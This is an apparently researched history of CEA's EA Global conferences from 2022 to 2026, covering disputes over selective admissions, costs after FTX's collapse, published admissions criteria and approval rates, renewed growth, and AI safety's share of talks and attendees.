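Nathan mainly worried that attendees would spend their time on less valuable conversations. Restricting the app would not prevent this, because many useful meetings happen by chance. Alexander did not see how extra people would do much harm, since an expert on plant-based meat was already surrounded by AI researchers, epidemiologists and economists, and had to plan her conversations carefully anyway.

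For example, if 30 of 1,500 attendees work on something useful to this expert, a stranger next to her at lunch has a 2% chance of being one of them. If another 3,000 people come and none of them can help her, the chance falls to about 0.7%. She would meet few of those 30 people at lunch either way, so Alexander seems right about her. The change would matter more to someone who enjoys talking to almost any committed member of the movement, because most of the people around him would be newcomers.

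Senior attendees made a better case for selection. Howie Lempel wrote that he was more willing to accept meetings with people he didn't know because CEA screened applicants. Another commenter had skipped some conferences because so many meetings were exhausting, and said a less selective event would have appealed even less. A newcomer who wants advice from someone experienced could therefore gain more from a smaller event where that person accepts the meeting than from a larger one that person skips. CEA's advisers, who included heads of organisations in the movement, also preferred selective events. They had an obvious interest in protecting their own time, but they were also the people others most wanted to meet.

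Lempel's reason would still hold if CEA admitted everyone to the conference but kept the app selective, since he would know that anyone who could book a meeting had passed the screening. That arrangement would do less to address Oliver Habryka's objection. In 2019 he had wanted a much larger conference, but he now said he would probably stop coming to one that anyone could attend, because he didn't expect to share its culture. He saw admissions as one of the few remaining ways to influence how the movement grew.

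An organiser of EAGxBerlin raised the question of cost, asking whether anyone would give up five conferences of 1,000 people for one of 10,000, and noted that a failed experiment on that scale would disappoint thousands. CEA's staff also pointed to the drawbacks of the more open 2016 conference. These are good reasons not to rush into building an enormous event, but they do not explain why CEA rejected people when it had room for them. According to Nathan, CEA never turned anyone away from San Francisco for lack of space, and the venue for its next conference in the area could hold at least 2,500.

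CEA also used applications to screen out people who had caused trouble at earlier events or seemed likely to. One supporter of an open conference suggested banning known offenders by name, but an application might reveal warning signs about someone nobody had reported. CEA could screen for this without also requiring applicants to show a deep commitment to effective altruism. A first-time attendee in Washington suggested roughly that CEA keep out scammers and wreckers and let sincere people in.

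### Constance Li's three rejections

Alexander had illustrated the hurt of rejection with an anonymous comment from someone who had changed careers for the movement. The commenter, a doctor named Constance Li, identified herself on the Effective Altruism Forum on 23 September 2022, the day the Washington conference opened. She published a detailed account of her applications, with screenshots of her correspondence with CEA.

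Li had joined the movement in 2010, after hearing the philosopher Peter Singer speak at her university. She led a successful campaign there for cage-free eggs, which she said had since shifted over $2 million of the university's spending to them. She had planned to become a vet, but trained as a doctor instead because the movement then recommended earning a high salary and donating much of it. During her residency she mostly lost touch with other members, though she kept donating and helped neuter hundreds of stray cats.

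CEA first rejected her for London in the winter of 2021. She had assumed the application was a formality and put little effort into it. In April 2022 she applied for Washington and heard nothing for four months. Her Facebook comment about feeling disillusioned led to a call of over an hour with CEA's Amy Labenz in August. Labenz advised her on getting involved again and encouraged her to add to her application, but CEA rejected the April version a week later.

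Li spent two hours on her third attempt. She described her medical practice, which was bringing in $60,000 a month after nine months, and her plan to hire people for animal welfare projects. She dropped the names of well-known people, including Bankman-Fried, who had done the statistics for her egg campaign. A well-connected friend also recommended her. CEA rejected her again on 13 September and confirmed that it would not give feedback. Labenz had earlier asked her not to take the judgment personally, which Li found hard to reconcile with Nathan's statement that everyone above the bar got in.

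Without an explanation, Li thought of many possible reasons, including that CEA cared less about animals than it used to, saw her as a troublemaker after her Facebook comment, or thought her projects were badly researched. She proposed that staff mark each rejected application with a broad reason, so that an assistant could send a matching template with suggestions. She also wanted CEA to survey the people it rejected, publish its rejection rates and its internal report on the cost of rejection, and let outsiders audit a random sample of decisions. She argued that whether people applied again was a poor sign of how they felt, because they could resubmit old answers using autofill while growing more disillusioned each time.

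Labenz replied that she had told Li on the call why CEA had rejected her at first, and that Li's post did not reflect this. Li acknowledged that she had left the call with a distinct reason, but said she did not trust CEA enough to believe it was the only one or a good one. A commenter thought it disingenuous to omit the reason and then list guesses. The omission was serious because readers could not judge the decision without the reason, though the reason does not explain the outcome of the third application, on which CEA gave no feedback.

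The two also remembered the call differently. Labenz recalled Li saying she wasn't interested in an EAGx. Li said she was open to one, but had a scheduling conflict with the online event and did not want to travel far at the time. Labenz added that she had not given Li permission to publish their private messages and felt uncomfortable about it.

Readers of the application disagreed about it. Some were surprised that CEA had rejected Li, one agreed with CEA, and another advised her to cut the text to a quarter of its length and keep the medical practice and the animal work. When someone asked whether CEA would explain its decision publicly if Li consented, Labenz said she would stick to CEA's policy of not discussing individual applications. In an earlier reply under *Open EA Global*, CEA had said that many upset applicants had been rejected for clear reasons of "background or behavior" that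 it could not share. CEA did not say that this applied to Li. The policy protects applicants, but a general statement like this casts suspicion on everyone who complains, and none of them can clear themselves.

### What "gatekeeping" meant

Li was one of several people who complained of gatekeeping. The word covers at least four criticisms: that CEA had too few places, that its criteria were unclear, that it selected for agreement, and that it was judging people's worth.

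Lack of space limited admissions to EA Global before the pandemic, but by Nathan's account it no longer affected them in 2022. The growth in attendance fits his account. The evidence therefore does not support the charge that EA Global had too few places that year, and a larger venue would not have helped Li.

There is much better evidence that CEA's admission criteria were unclear. Its emails and FAQ wrongly described a shortage of places, and staff corrected them only after readers complained. The standards had also changed over the years. In a comment on *Open EA Global*, a software developer wrote that CEA had rejected them twice despite years of commitment but had accepted their partner, a newcomer who just wanted to attend for fun. A CEA staff member guessed that this had happened while CEA was experimenting with favoring people who were not yet deeply involved. In *EA Global in 2022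 and plans for 2023*, CEA acknowledged that it could have communicated better and had been slow to answer applicants. It later published fuller criteria.

It is harder to tell whether CEA selected for agreement. Habryka, who approved of selection, believed that reviewers checked whether an applicant's idea of effective altruism was very different from that of most of its leaders. CEA's staff replied that they wanted attendees to understand the movement's ideas, but were wary of applicants "guessing the teacher's password", or repeating the right words without understanding them. They said an applicant who knew little about effective altruism could still do well by arguing for a clear plan, or by explaining what she was unsure about and which options she was weighing. Labenz said CEA did not penalise people for favouring animal welfare, global health, existential risk reduction or another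 prominent approach in the movement.

That assurance covers disagreement among the movement's established causes, but it doesn't obviously cover someone like Alexander's campaigner against alcohol, whose cause was not prominent. In *Who's interested in an EA unconference style virtual convening*, a commenter who had long been close to the movement felt that some application questions were about "proving one's fidelity to the EA cause". Li filled her third application with the movement's favourite terms and was still rejected, which suggests that using the right words was not enough. CEA published no comparison of the views of accepted and rejected applicants, so the charge is possible but unproven.

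CEA feared that more openness would make this problem worse. Its staff refused to publish a recipe for admission because telling applicants what reviewers wanted to hear would defeat the purpose of some questions. A commenter under Li's post replied that reviewers could reject anyone who followed their advice literally but missed its purpose. This is fair for questions about a person's plans or reasoning, where applicants have to produce something of their own. A musician similarly argued that preparing for an audition is nearly the same as becoming a better musician, even if everyone knows what the judges listen for. Secrecy is easier to defend for questions meant to catch dishonesty or bad conduct.

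As in 2019, many people took rejection as a judgment of their worth. One commenter under Li's post said that a rejection in 2020 had contributed, along with other rejections, to a long depression. CEA repeatedly said that it was judging fit for one event, and there is no reason to think it meant more than that. But reviewers considered how involved applicants were, how well they reasoned and what they could offer others. People in the movement also respect these qualities, so a rejected applicant could reasonably suspect that CEA had found something lacking. Clearer reasons might have kept applicants from assuming the worst, but rejection would still have hurt.

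### What rejection cost someone looking for AI safety work

A rejected applicant lost access to the list of attendees and a weekend of easy introductions. *Apply for CEA event support* reports that organisations connected with the movement told CEA its conferences were an excellent place to hire. The same page cites a 2020 Open Philanthropy survey of people working on long-term priorities, in which about half of CEA's impact on respondents came through EA Global and EAGx. Respondents were already doing such work, so the survey cannot show how many rejected applicants would have found jobs if they had attended. It suggests, though, that missing the conference could matter, especially in a field where some people find work through acquaintances.

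One person commented on *Open EA Global* that CEA had rejected them at first, then accepted them once they had an internship at an organisation in the movement. They had hardly changed in between, but could now list the internship on their application. The internship may well have made them more useful to other attendees. Still, an engineer who hoped to meet her first AI safety employer at EA Global could find it harder to get in than if she had already met one.

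A commenter under Li's post argued that rejection could be easier to accept for someone in AI safety than for an animal advocate. If CEA turned away the 130th applicant who wanted to try AI safety research, the conversations about AI might go better without him, and his cause would still be well represented. An animal advocate had more reason to fear that her cause would go unheard. This argument may console an applicant who thinks only about the cause, but it doesn't help one who also needs a job.

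He had other options. He could update his application, as a startup founder had done successfully that year after an initial rejection. He could also apply directly to employers and funders, since CEA said it did not share rejections with them. He could try an EAGx, including one held online in October, or seek individual advice from 80,000 Hours, which accepted the newcomer whom both EAGxBerlin and Washington had turned away. Online courses and local groups were also available, and Li had felt much less disillusioned after joining events in New York. None of these brought as many potential employers together in one place, but an applicant who wanted, for example, advice on a first project might not need that many.

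### The collapse of FTX

FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, less than two months after the Washington conference. CEA then warned that it would probably spend less on EA Global, EAGx and its other events, affecting travel grants, catering, tickets and support for volunteers. Some cuts would have been likely even if FTX had survived. Open Philanthropy also had less money, partly because stock markets had fallen, and the movement's growth had given grantmakers more projects to choose from.

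The cuts also revived the argument about who the conferences were for. In *EA crossroads?*, a contributor who wanted to rename EA Global said that reduced funding for travel and food made it clear that the event was mainly for elite, credentialed or wealthy people. This was an overstatement, since CEA had not announced an end to travel grants. But applicants whom CEA admitted would still be excluded if they could not afford the flight.

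## 2023–2026: smaller budgets, published admissions rules and renewed growth

### Where the money went

CEA had already booked the venues for its first two conferences of 2023 when FTX collapsed, so costs fell slowly. The Bay Area conference that year cost about $2 million and London about £2 million, compared with $3.6 million for San Francisco in 2022, the most expensive EA Global ever. These figures exclude staff salaries, software and offices, which CEA thought would add about a quarter.

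Nearly two-thirds of the London budget went on the venue and catering. CEA spent £110,000 on travel grants and £107,000 on printing and signs. Few buildings in any city can hold 1,500 people, and CEA could name only four in the Bay Area that might suit the event. Most such venues require customers to use the in-house caterer. For the Boston event later that year, the caterer charged $65 per person for dinner and $8 for a cup of tea, and CEA expected three meals and a few snacks to cost $550,000.

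CEA considered going back to two conferences a year and looked briefly at places further from the big cities. It kept three conferences, and it stayed in the cities because the savings from moving seemed small and it thought the best-connected people, who give others advice and funding, would be much less likely to come.

CEA cut spending on the events themselves. According to *Update on EA Global costs and 2024 CEA events team* (2024), it stopped serving dinner on Saturdays and Sundays and hired someone to do production work that it had paid a company for. In Boston it saved over $260,000 on food and drink and about $55,000 more by removing one stage. Only a couple of people complained in the feedback survey that there were too few talks. Spending on the venue and catering in London fell from $1.7 million in 2023 to $800,000 in 2024, or from about $1,130 per attendee to $570.

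Attendees also paid more. CEA had planned to raise the default ticket price from $200 to about $500, where it remains. The average cost per attendee therefore depends on whether the figure is gross (everything CEA spent on the event) or net (that spending minus attendees' contributions).

| EA Global | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Gross cost per attendee | About $2,000 | About $1,600 |
| Contributions from attendees | About $282,000 | About $675,000 |
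| Share of costs that contributions covered | 4.7% | 16% |
| Net cost per attendee | About $1,900 | About $1,300 |

The gross figure had also been about $2,000 in 2022. CEA did not adjust any of these amounts for inflation.

Attendees seem to have minded the cuts very little. They were slightly more likely to recommend the 2024 conferences than those of 2023. They made slightly fewer connections each, but still the second-highest number on record. CEA defines a connection as someone an attendee would now feel comfortable asking for a favour. These surveys support the decision to serve fewer dinners, but they don't cover people who could no longer afford to come.

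### Was a large conference still worth it?

When CEA explained its costs in 2023, one commenter calculated that the $2,000 it spent per attendee could hire a London pub for an evening for about 100 people, at $20 each. The commenter bet that each of them would get more than 1% of the benefit of attending an EA Global.

Another commenter replied with the reasoning Oliver Habryka had used in 2019 to argue for larger events. If connections grow with the square of attendance, an event with a tenth of the people and a tenth of the time produces a thousandth of the connections. The pub event also costs a thousandth as much, so it is no cheaper per connection. A third commenter pointed out that a day has only so many half-hour slots, so doubling attendance cannot quadruple the number of meetings.

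This correction changes the answer, because if the number of meetings each person holds depends only on the time available, the pub produces a hundredth of the meetings for a thousandth of the money, or ten times as many per dollar. But this assumes that all meetings are equally useful. CEA's staff replied that experts will travel to speak to hundreds of people but not to a roomful, and that someone looking for new opportunities needs to talk to a wide range of people. A pub full of Londoners, for example, may contain nobody who hires for the narrow kind of AI safety work that an attendee wants to do.

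Online conferences were a more serious alternative because people could attend from anywhere. CEA found that they produced about half as many connections per person as in-person conferences, at a far lower cost. Eli Nathan conceded that CEA might run only online events if it cared solely about connections per dollar. He thought people were much less likely to make a big career change after an online event than after an in-person one, but CEA had no measure of career changes per dollar to check this.

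### Travel money and the fall in applications

CEA became more careful with travel grants after being generous in 2022, and some of the people it admitted could not afford to attend. In 2024, 216 people cancelled their tickets for this reason, about 30% of all cancellations. Another 360 people did not come after CEA refused them travel support for the Bay Area or London, though some of them may have had other reasons. CEA's staff guessed that lack of money kept hundreds of people away that year.

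The timing of a travel funding decision could matter as much as the amount. In a comment under *Announcing EA Global 2025*, an applicant to the London conference said they needed to apply for a visa immediately but could travel only if CEA paid for their flight and accommodation. They had not yet heard whether it would, and asked whether to apply for the visa anyway. CEA's website now asks applicants not to make plans that assume they will receive support.

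In the past, attendees used only 70–75% of the travel support CEA approved. According to *A reflection on EA Global London*, they used about 98% for London in 2025, after CEA tried to direct support to people who could not come without it. This increase doesn't prove that CEA chose the neediest people, since someone who could have paid for the flight would also use a grant.

Applications fell from 5,988 in 2022 to 4,036 in 2023 and 3,460 in 2024, although CEA held three conferences each year. CEA blamed cuts in travel support, a general slowdown in community building and its own limited marketing. It also suspected that many people overestimated how hard it was to get in. Some people had told CEA that they stayed away because they doubted their attendance was worth the cost to the organisers.

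CEA did not estimate how much each of these mattered. At least two-thirds of the fall came in the first year, right after FTX's collapse, and could be explained equally well by travel money or by damage to the movement's reputation. CEA told people who worried about wasting its money to leave that judgement to the organisers, and said it was willing to pay for the attendance of anyone it admitted.

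### The admissions bar that CEA published

In late 2024, CEA published an account of its admissions bar for EA Global, two years after Constance Li and others had complained that they couldn't tell what CEA was looking for. CEA still withheld some details, and the account did not cover EAGx conferences.

One member of the admissions team reads each application, which consists mainly of three short questions. One or two colleagues also read borderline applications. They may search for the applicant online, look at a LinkedIn profile or contact a reference. If they still need more information, they ask for it only in general terms, so the applicant has to guess what was missing.

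The first of CEA's two main criteria is "EA context", an applicant's understanding of the movement's core ideas. Reviewers care about how well she has thought about these ideas rather than how long she has known about them. She may disagree with most of the movement. In CEA's example, an applicant acknowledges that others don't consider her cause a priority and explains why she thinks they are mistaken. If she only writes that a cause is "obviously in line with EA principles", reviewers can't tell whether she disagrees with the movement's ideas or misunderstands them.

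The second criterion is whether the applicant is in a position to make progress in work that follows from those ideas, or to help others do so. Applicants don't need a settled plan. CEA gives the example of a molecular biologist about to finish a PhD who leans towards alternative proteins but is also looking into biosecurity. She can explain what she is weighing up, and the conference might help her decide.

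From 2024, CEA gave less weight to EA context for people well into their careers, because it wanted more of them to come. Its examples include a newcomer to the movement with at least 15 years' experience in running and governing charities, and someone with good connections among philanthropists. By the same logic, a security engineer or civil servant who had never read any EA writing could be welcome if AI safety groups lacked people with their skills. CEA had already favoured such applicants informally in 2019.

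CEA may reject people who mainly want to learn or to meet like-minded people. If an applicant's project, such as volunteering at a local animal shelter, has no clear connection to the movement's ideas, CEA may also reject her unless she explains the connection. Someone who wants to organise a university group needs to show that she knows the ideas she plans to teach.

CEA says it may reject an applicant who writes only "I plan to start an AI safety organisation" and gives no evidence of relevant experience, because reviewers can't see how the plan would work or why this person could carry it out. The applicant could say which kind of test or policy the organisation would work on, what she has already tried, and whom she needs to meet. A beginner who can't yet answer these questions would probably do better with a smaller plan, such as choosing between engineering and policy after an introductory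 course. CEA accepts uncertainty if the applicant explains it.

CEA advises applicants to use bullet points and specific facts, and says it ignores personal stories and polished prose. It also advises applicants who mention that a careers adviser told them to apply to name the adviser so that staff can check. Offering to volunteer does not affect admission.

These rules are much clearer than anything applicants had in 2022, but they still leave a lot to the reviewer's judgment. Two reviewers could disagree about whether someone has "sufficient" understanding, and for most applications only one decides. CEA admits that the process is subjective and that it makes mistakes.

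### What the approval rates mean

CEA published its approval rates at the same time. The last column below follows from the other two.

| Year | Conferences | Applicants | Approval rate | Rejections (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Bay Area, London | 1,414 | 67.69% | About 460 |
| 2021 | London | 1,768 | 91.91% | About 140 |
| 2022 | London, San Francisco, Washington | 5,988 | 75.95% | About 1,440 |
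| 2023 | Bay Area, London, Boston | 4,036 | 76.16% | About 960 |
| 2024 | Bay Area, London, Boston | 3,460 | 84.45% | About 540 |

The rate for 2021 is unusually high because CEA also invited people to attend virtually. CEA received almost two and a half times as many applications in 2024 as in 2019, but it held three events instead of two, so applications per event rose by only about 63%.

CEA rejected about 900 fewer applications in 2024 than in 2022, and its rejection rate fell from 24% to under 16%. But it also approved about 1,600 fewer applications.

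The higher approval rate doesn't prove that CEA lowered its bar either. Suppose CEA had used the same standard in both years. About 4,550 applicants would have met it in 2022 and 1,440 would not. By 2024, 36% of the first group and 63% of the second would have stopped applying, which would have raised the approval rate to 84%. This could easily have happened. CEA advertised much less, and people with only a passing interest in the movement are less likely to apply without the offer of a free flight. People CEA had already rejected may also have given up.

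CEA described its 2024 admissions standard as roughly the one it had used since 2023, with small adjustments. It suspected that its allowance for experienced newcomers had helped raise the approval rate. The increase probably came partly from this more generous rule and partly from a different pool of applicants. To separate the two effects, current reviewers could judge a sample of 2022 applications without knowing the original decisions.

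Between 2022 and 2023, the approval rate hardly changed, although CEA revised its admissions bar and the number of applicants fell by a third. The approval rate alone is therefore poor evidence of whether the bar rose, fell or stayed the same.

Several readers had assumed that CEA rejected far more people. One called the 84% acceptance rate "a real spit in the face" to those CEA had turned away in earlier years. Another replied that acceptance didn't measure moral worth, and that CEA had admitted plenty of people with no achievements in the movement while rejecting some with impressive ones. That reply is sensible, but it is probably less consoling to rejected applicants when most applicants are accepted.

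The figure was more useful to people who had not yet applied. One reader who had been accepted several times described spending three or more hours on a new application, and said the approval rate made it feel safe to spend less. Someone else was shocked that three short questions could take more than an hour. CEA confirmed that applicants could reuse old answers and that it did not hold people reapplying after a rejection to a higher standard.

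### Why not admit everyone?

A commenter asked why CEA didn't admit everyone except in extreme cases, since it approved 84% of applicants and believed that its reputation for selectiveness was keeping good people away. The commenter argued that the conference would gain people who had been too discouraged to apply, that it would only have to accept the other 16% in exchange, and that there was no sign of a large unqualified crowd wanting to attend. The commenter acknowledged that people attracted by open admissions might be much worse than the current applicants.

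CEA's reply focused on that last possibility. Applying to a selective conference takes time and may end in rejection, so many people who expect to be rejected never apply. Without the admissions bar, they might come in large numbers. CEA was not sure that enough suitable people who had been discouraged from applying would also come to make up for this.

In 2024 about 2,920 applications were successful and 540 were not, so admitting everyone who applied would have made the rejected applicants 16% of the total. If open admission had also attracted, hypothetically, 500 suitable people and 2,000 unsuitable ones, the rejected applicants and unsuitable newcomers together would have made up 43%. With 500 of each, they would have made up 23%. The commenter's argument depends on open admission attracting few unsuitable people, and we can't work out from the approval rate how many it would attract.

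The best evidence on this point is from 2022, when CEA advertised widely and paid for travel. It rejected about 1,440 applications even with a bar in place, so the pool of people who wanted to come but did not meet its standard was once much larger. That supports CEA's caution, but a conference without travel grants would attract fewer of them, and some of the people it rejected in 2022 might have been good to talk to.

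CEA also repeated its 2022 worry about chance conversations and added that the damage could build up. If these conversations became less useful, people might mingle less and senior professionals might stop coming. An open conference could plausibly decline this way over several years, but CEA offered no data on how far quality would have to fall before the decline began.

Another commenter pointed out that most business conferences accept anyone willing to pay, and found it strange that CEA worried about falling numbers while making people apply. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a business conference can cover its costs by admitting more people, whereas CEA lost an average of $1,300 on each attendee in 2024. But many event costs are fixed, so adding one more person to a hall CEA has already hired costs much less than the average per attendee.

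Someone else wanted to keep the admissions standard but shorten the form. People who applied early could answer fewer questions and receive either an acceptance or a request for the full application. CEA liked the idea but said its small team could not always add steps to the process. When most applicants succeed, this still seems better than abolishing admissions, because it saves obvious candidates time and lets reviewers concentrate on doubtful ones. Organisers of local groups suggested something similar, a referral code to give to members they wanted to recommend.

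### Growth in 2025

In 2025, CEA set out to reverse the decline. It aimed for 3,500 attendees at its in-person EA Globals, up from 2,870 the year before. It dropped the 2024 Bay Area conference's focus on global catastrophic risks and planned to spend more on outreach and travel grants.

*CEA is growing again* (Li, McCurdy and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of different people who attended an EA Global rose 28%, from 2,294 in 2024 to 2,943 in 2025. The 2024 figure is lower than the 2,870 attendances for that year because someone who goes to both London and Boston counts once as a person but twice as an attendance. The target of 3,500 was for attendances. If people attended as many events each in 2025 as in 2024, the 2025 total was about 3,700 attendances, which is above the target.

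London was the largest of the three conferences and, at the time, the largest EA Global ever. It had 1,596 attendees, 12% more than in 2024. The net cost was about $850 per person, compared with a 2024 average of $1,300 net and $1,600 gross. Location explains part of the difference, because CEA had already found a cheap London venue in 2024, while that year's Bay Area conference cost about $1,900 per person.

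When CEA asked London attendees how likely they were to recommend EA Global to a friend or colleague with similar interests, the average answer was 9.07 out of 10, the highest CEA had recorded for an EA Global. A third of attendees answered, and those who enjoyed the weekend may have been more likely to reply. Earlier scores have the same problem, so the comparison over time is more informative than the score itself.

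In October CEA moved its East Coast conference to New York, where it had never held an EA Global. Robert Harling, the programme lead, was excited to be in the media capital of the world, close to policy professionals and major donors. According to Li and colleagues, the move and more emails encouraging people to sign up were the two most successful steps in raising attendance that year.

The New York conference had roughly 1,000 attendees, an estimate based on results from a giving campaign. Zach and Oscar (2026), CEA's chief executive and chief of staff, wrote that attendees made 41 pledges to give away 10% of their income and 37 trial pledges. They put the combined total at 8% of attendees.

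CEA's staff said they achieved this growth without lowering the admissions bar. This is plausible, since the two steps they credit would bring in more people under any bar. But in December 2024 the events team wrote that it had adjusted the bar to admit people with scarce skills who were not yet deeply involved. Both statements can be true if CEA kept the loosened 2024 bar in 2025. The published approval rates stop at 2024, so they don't show whether reviewers became more lenient afterwards.

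The growth also means less than some of CEA's language suggests. CEA sorts people into tiers of involvement, and anyone who attends an EA Global automatically enters the "Committing to Impact" tier. That tier grew by about 25% in 2025, partly because more people came to the conferences. An engineer who attended but didn't change her career would count as much as one who left her job for AI safety. CEA acknowledges that the tiers measure contact with its programmes and may misclassify individuals.

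Li and colleagues credit the increase to greater focus and better outreach. Higher spending was not the main reason, since CEA's overall spending rose by 0.4% in 2025 by Zach and Oscar's calculation, which excludes projects that joined the organisation that year. The recovery started from a low base. CEA approved about 4,550 applications in 2022, more than one and a half times the number of people who attended in 2025, though not everyone approved attends and some people may have applied more than once.

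### The 2026 conferences

CEA held three EA Globals again in 2026. It published expected attendance for San Francisco and London before the events.

| Conference | Dates | What CEA said about its size |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 13–15 February | More than 1,000 expected |
| London | 29–31 May | Likely to be the largest EA Global yet |
| New York | 16–18 October | Attendance cited afterwards as a sign of recovery, without a number |

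The forecasts for the first two conferences came from Solar. London needed more than 1,596 people to set a record. Solar had a good track record, having expected over 1,500 in London the year before. Still, not everyone who applies attends, and people cancel. CEA used to report attendance on a public dashboard, but a staff member wrote in a comment under *CEA is growing again* that other projects had taken priority over maintaining it.

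The New York conference, listed in the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Connect with others dedicated to doing good better*, took place while the movement was under attack for its influence on AI policy. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had accused organisations connected with effective altruism of belonging to a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that wanted tougher regulation. In AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), CEA's head, Zachary Robinson, pointed to attendance in New York as evidence that the movement was recovering from the years after FTX. He also thought the hostile attention had made people curious.

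Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher who attended the New York conference, told AFP that he had once found the movement's interest in AI "a little bit off-putting" and now believed he had been completely wrong. One interview can't show how common this change of mind was among attendees, or whether the conference contributed to it.

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) does not appear to have changed its main admissions criteria since 2024. *EA Global 2026* still referred applicants to CEA's late-2024 explanation of its admissions bar. CEA no longer admits anyone under 18, even with a chaperone, because of its insurance.

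The invitations make admission sound easier than it is under the rules. In May 2026, Solar wrote that the bar was "more accessible than people often assume" and encouraged anyone working on or seriously exploring an important problem to apply. An AI safety researcher with no interest in effective altruism might be admitted if she had years of useful experience, but a student with no such interest would still have to show that she understood the movement's ideas.

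CEA aimed for growth of 10–15% across its programmes in 2026, deliberately less than it had achieved the year before, so that it could prepare for more ambitious targets from 2027. If EA Global alone grew at that rate, it would have between about 3,240 and 3,380 unique attendees. CEA has announced 2027 conferences in San Francisco on 19–21 March and London on 28–30 May, and it hopes to confirm another on the East Coast.

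## The share of AI safety in talks and attendance, 2015–2026

AI has been prominent at EA Global since Elon Musk's panel in 2015, but the published figures are too patchy to show how much its share has grown. They also measure different things. AI's share could mean the proportion of talks about AI, of attendees who work on AI safety, of attendees who rank it above every other cause, or of meetings and employers connected with it. These proportions can change independently, since a conference full of AI researchers could have few AI talks if the researchers spent the weekend in meetings.

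The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) has broken down its talks by cause for 2022 and 2023, but nobody seems to have published a similar breakdown of attendees, meetings or employers. SEADS, a group of data analysts in Switzerland, studied CEA's attendee surveys from 2018 to 2020 and reported age, gender and ethnicity, but not cause. CEA counted more than 18,000 attendees since 2018 in its review of EA Global's first ten years, but didn't divide them by cause.

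### What the talks covered

In 2022, 54% of the content at EA Global and EAGx conferences cut across causes, covering topics such as policy, rationality, growing the movement and choosing between causes, according to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Moderation and Content*. About half of the rest was on existential risk, especially from AI and pandemics. The 2023 figures in Robinson's *CEA will continue to take a "principles-first" approach to EA* (2024) cover only the three main stages at EA Global. A third of that content cut across causes, and 64% of the rest was on existential risk.

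CEA gave the figures for each cause as shares of cause-specific content. The table converts them into shares of the whole programme.

| Subject | 2022, EA Global and EAGx | 2023, EA Global main stages |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-cause | 54% | 33% |
| Existential risk | About 23% | About 43% |
| Animal welfare | About 9% | About 10% |
| Global health and development | About 9% | About 14% |
| Other causes | About 5% | None listed |

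Most of the apparent near-doubling of existential risk's share in a year comes from the drop in cross-cause content. If cross-cause content had stayed at 54%, existential risk's share would have risen only to about 29%. The drop may be due to how content was counted. In a footnote to his post, Zach Robinson wrote that cross-cause content would make up more of the total if he included meetups, workshops and speed meetings. The 2022 figures also cover regional events with other organisers. The figures are from only two consecutive years and were counted differently, so they can't establish a trend.

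Neither year's figures separate AI from pandemics and other existential risks. AI talks could make up less than the 43% in the table, or more if CEA counted talks on AI policy as cross-cause. For London 2024, CEA expected about half the content to be on AI and other global catastrophic risks (dangers that could harm people worldwide). It did not say whether this meant half of all content or half of the cause-specific sessions.

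The only source for London 2025 is a list of highlights in *A reflection on EA Global London*. It includes the development economist Rachel Glennerster, a panel on insect farming and early results from a model of digital consciousness. The organisers wanted the programme to show both the movement's roots and the ways it was changing, so their highlights can't be used to estimate how much of it was about AI.

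CEA doesn't claim to be neutral about talks, since slots are limited. It starts from the views of heavily involved members of the movement, who it believes would on average devote more than half of the movement's future resources to existential risk. It then shifts some content away from existential risk so that attendees don't feel they are supposed to agree. Its introductory materials lean slightly more towards existential risk than its conferences do, partly because AI takes longer to explain than bed nets.

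Individual organisers can also change the balance of topics. In 2022 Angelina Li, who had just taken over content for EA Global, worked with colleagues who wanted more on animal welfare. She put together a panel on aquatic animals for London that included the founder of the Shrimp Welfare Project. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours then covered the project in a podcast interview, and it began to get much more attention. At one EAGx, by contrast, the content team asked a colleague from AI safety to concentrate on AI speakers, and an organiser later thought the team had failed to offer enough variety.

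### What attendees worked on

The only count of attendees by field is an informal poll from EA Global London in April 2022. One attendee asked 105 people which field they were in or, "more importantly", wanted to be in. Of these, 32 people (30%) said AI alignment or governance. Another 15 said community building, 11 didn't know, 10 said animal welfare, and 10 said biological risks, risks of extreme suffering or the long-term future in general. Seven said law or policy, five said global health, longevity or mental health, and five wanted to found charities, companies or movements. Four said climate change, four planned to earn money to donate, and the other two said operations and institutional decision-making.

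The pollster found all of these people in one room of the venue between 6:30 and 7:30 on Friday evening, and estimated that they were about a third of those present. Anyone elsewhere had no chance of being asked, and even a random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points. The pollster also chose the categories for sorting the answers, so an AI policy researcher could have been counted under law or policy. The question combined people who worked on AI safety with people who hoped to, which matters because many attendees are looking for a first job in the field.

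A commenter suggested counting people in the conference app instead. That would cover almost everyone, and CEA could probably still do it for recent conferences.

The poll suggests that the audience was more focused on existential risk than the talks were. Of the 61 people who named a cause rather than an activity such as community building or law, up to 42 (69%) were concerned with AI or other long-term risks. About half of CEA's cause-specific content that year was on existential risk. The difference fits CEA's policy of moving content away from existential risk, but a poll of one room is weak evidence.

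CEA's staff have a better idea of who attends because they read the applications. In late 2023 they wrote that the Bay Area conferences had historically attracted people focused on global catastrophic risks, and specifically on AI safety. They also expected most attendees at London 2024 to be focused on AI and other such risks. They gave no numbers, and "focused on" could mean working on these risks, wanting to work on them, or believing they are important.

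A person's job is also a poor guide to their top cause. Robinson cited a 2019 survey of the movement in which 42% of respondents had changed their top cause since joining, and people can change their minds faster than they change careers. An informal 2023 survey of CEA's own staff found that existential risk was the most common priority, followed by AI specifically, but it did not measure attendees' views.

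The best evidence on meetings is one attendee's account. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, had more than 25 one-to-ones at the 2024 Bay Area conference and a summit on existential risk, mostly with senior managers and researchers. In *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape* (2024), Todd reports that they described a big increase in the number of people working on AI safety. Part of the increase came from organisations moving existing effort into the field, such as the research group Rethink Priorities, which had started an AI policy think tank. AI's share of a conference could therefore grow even if the same people came every year. But Todd was asking specifically about catastrophic risks, so his meetings don't show what share of all meetings were about AI.

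### The 2024 conference on global catastrophic risks

CEA has devoted one EA Global to a particular group of causes. The Bay Area conference of 2–4 February 2024 covered global catastrophic risks, which CEA expected to mean mainly AI safety, biological risks and nuclear security. It also covered policy, community building and other work that might reduce those risks. People working on other causes could apply, and CEA judged them by the same standard but warned that they would probably get less out of the weekend.

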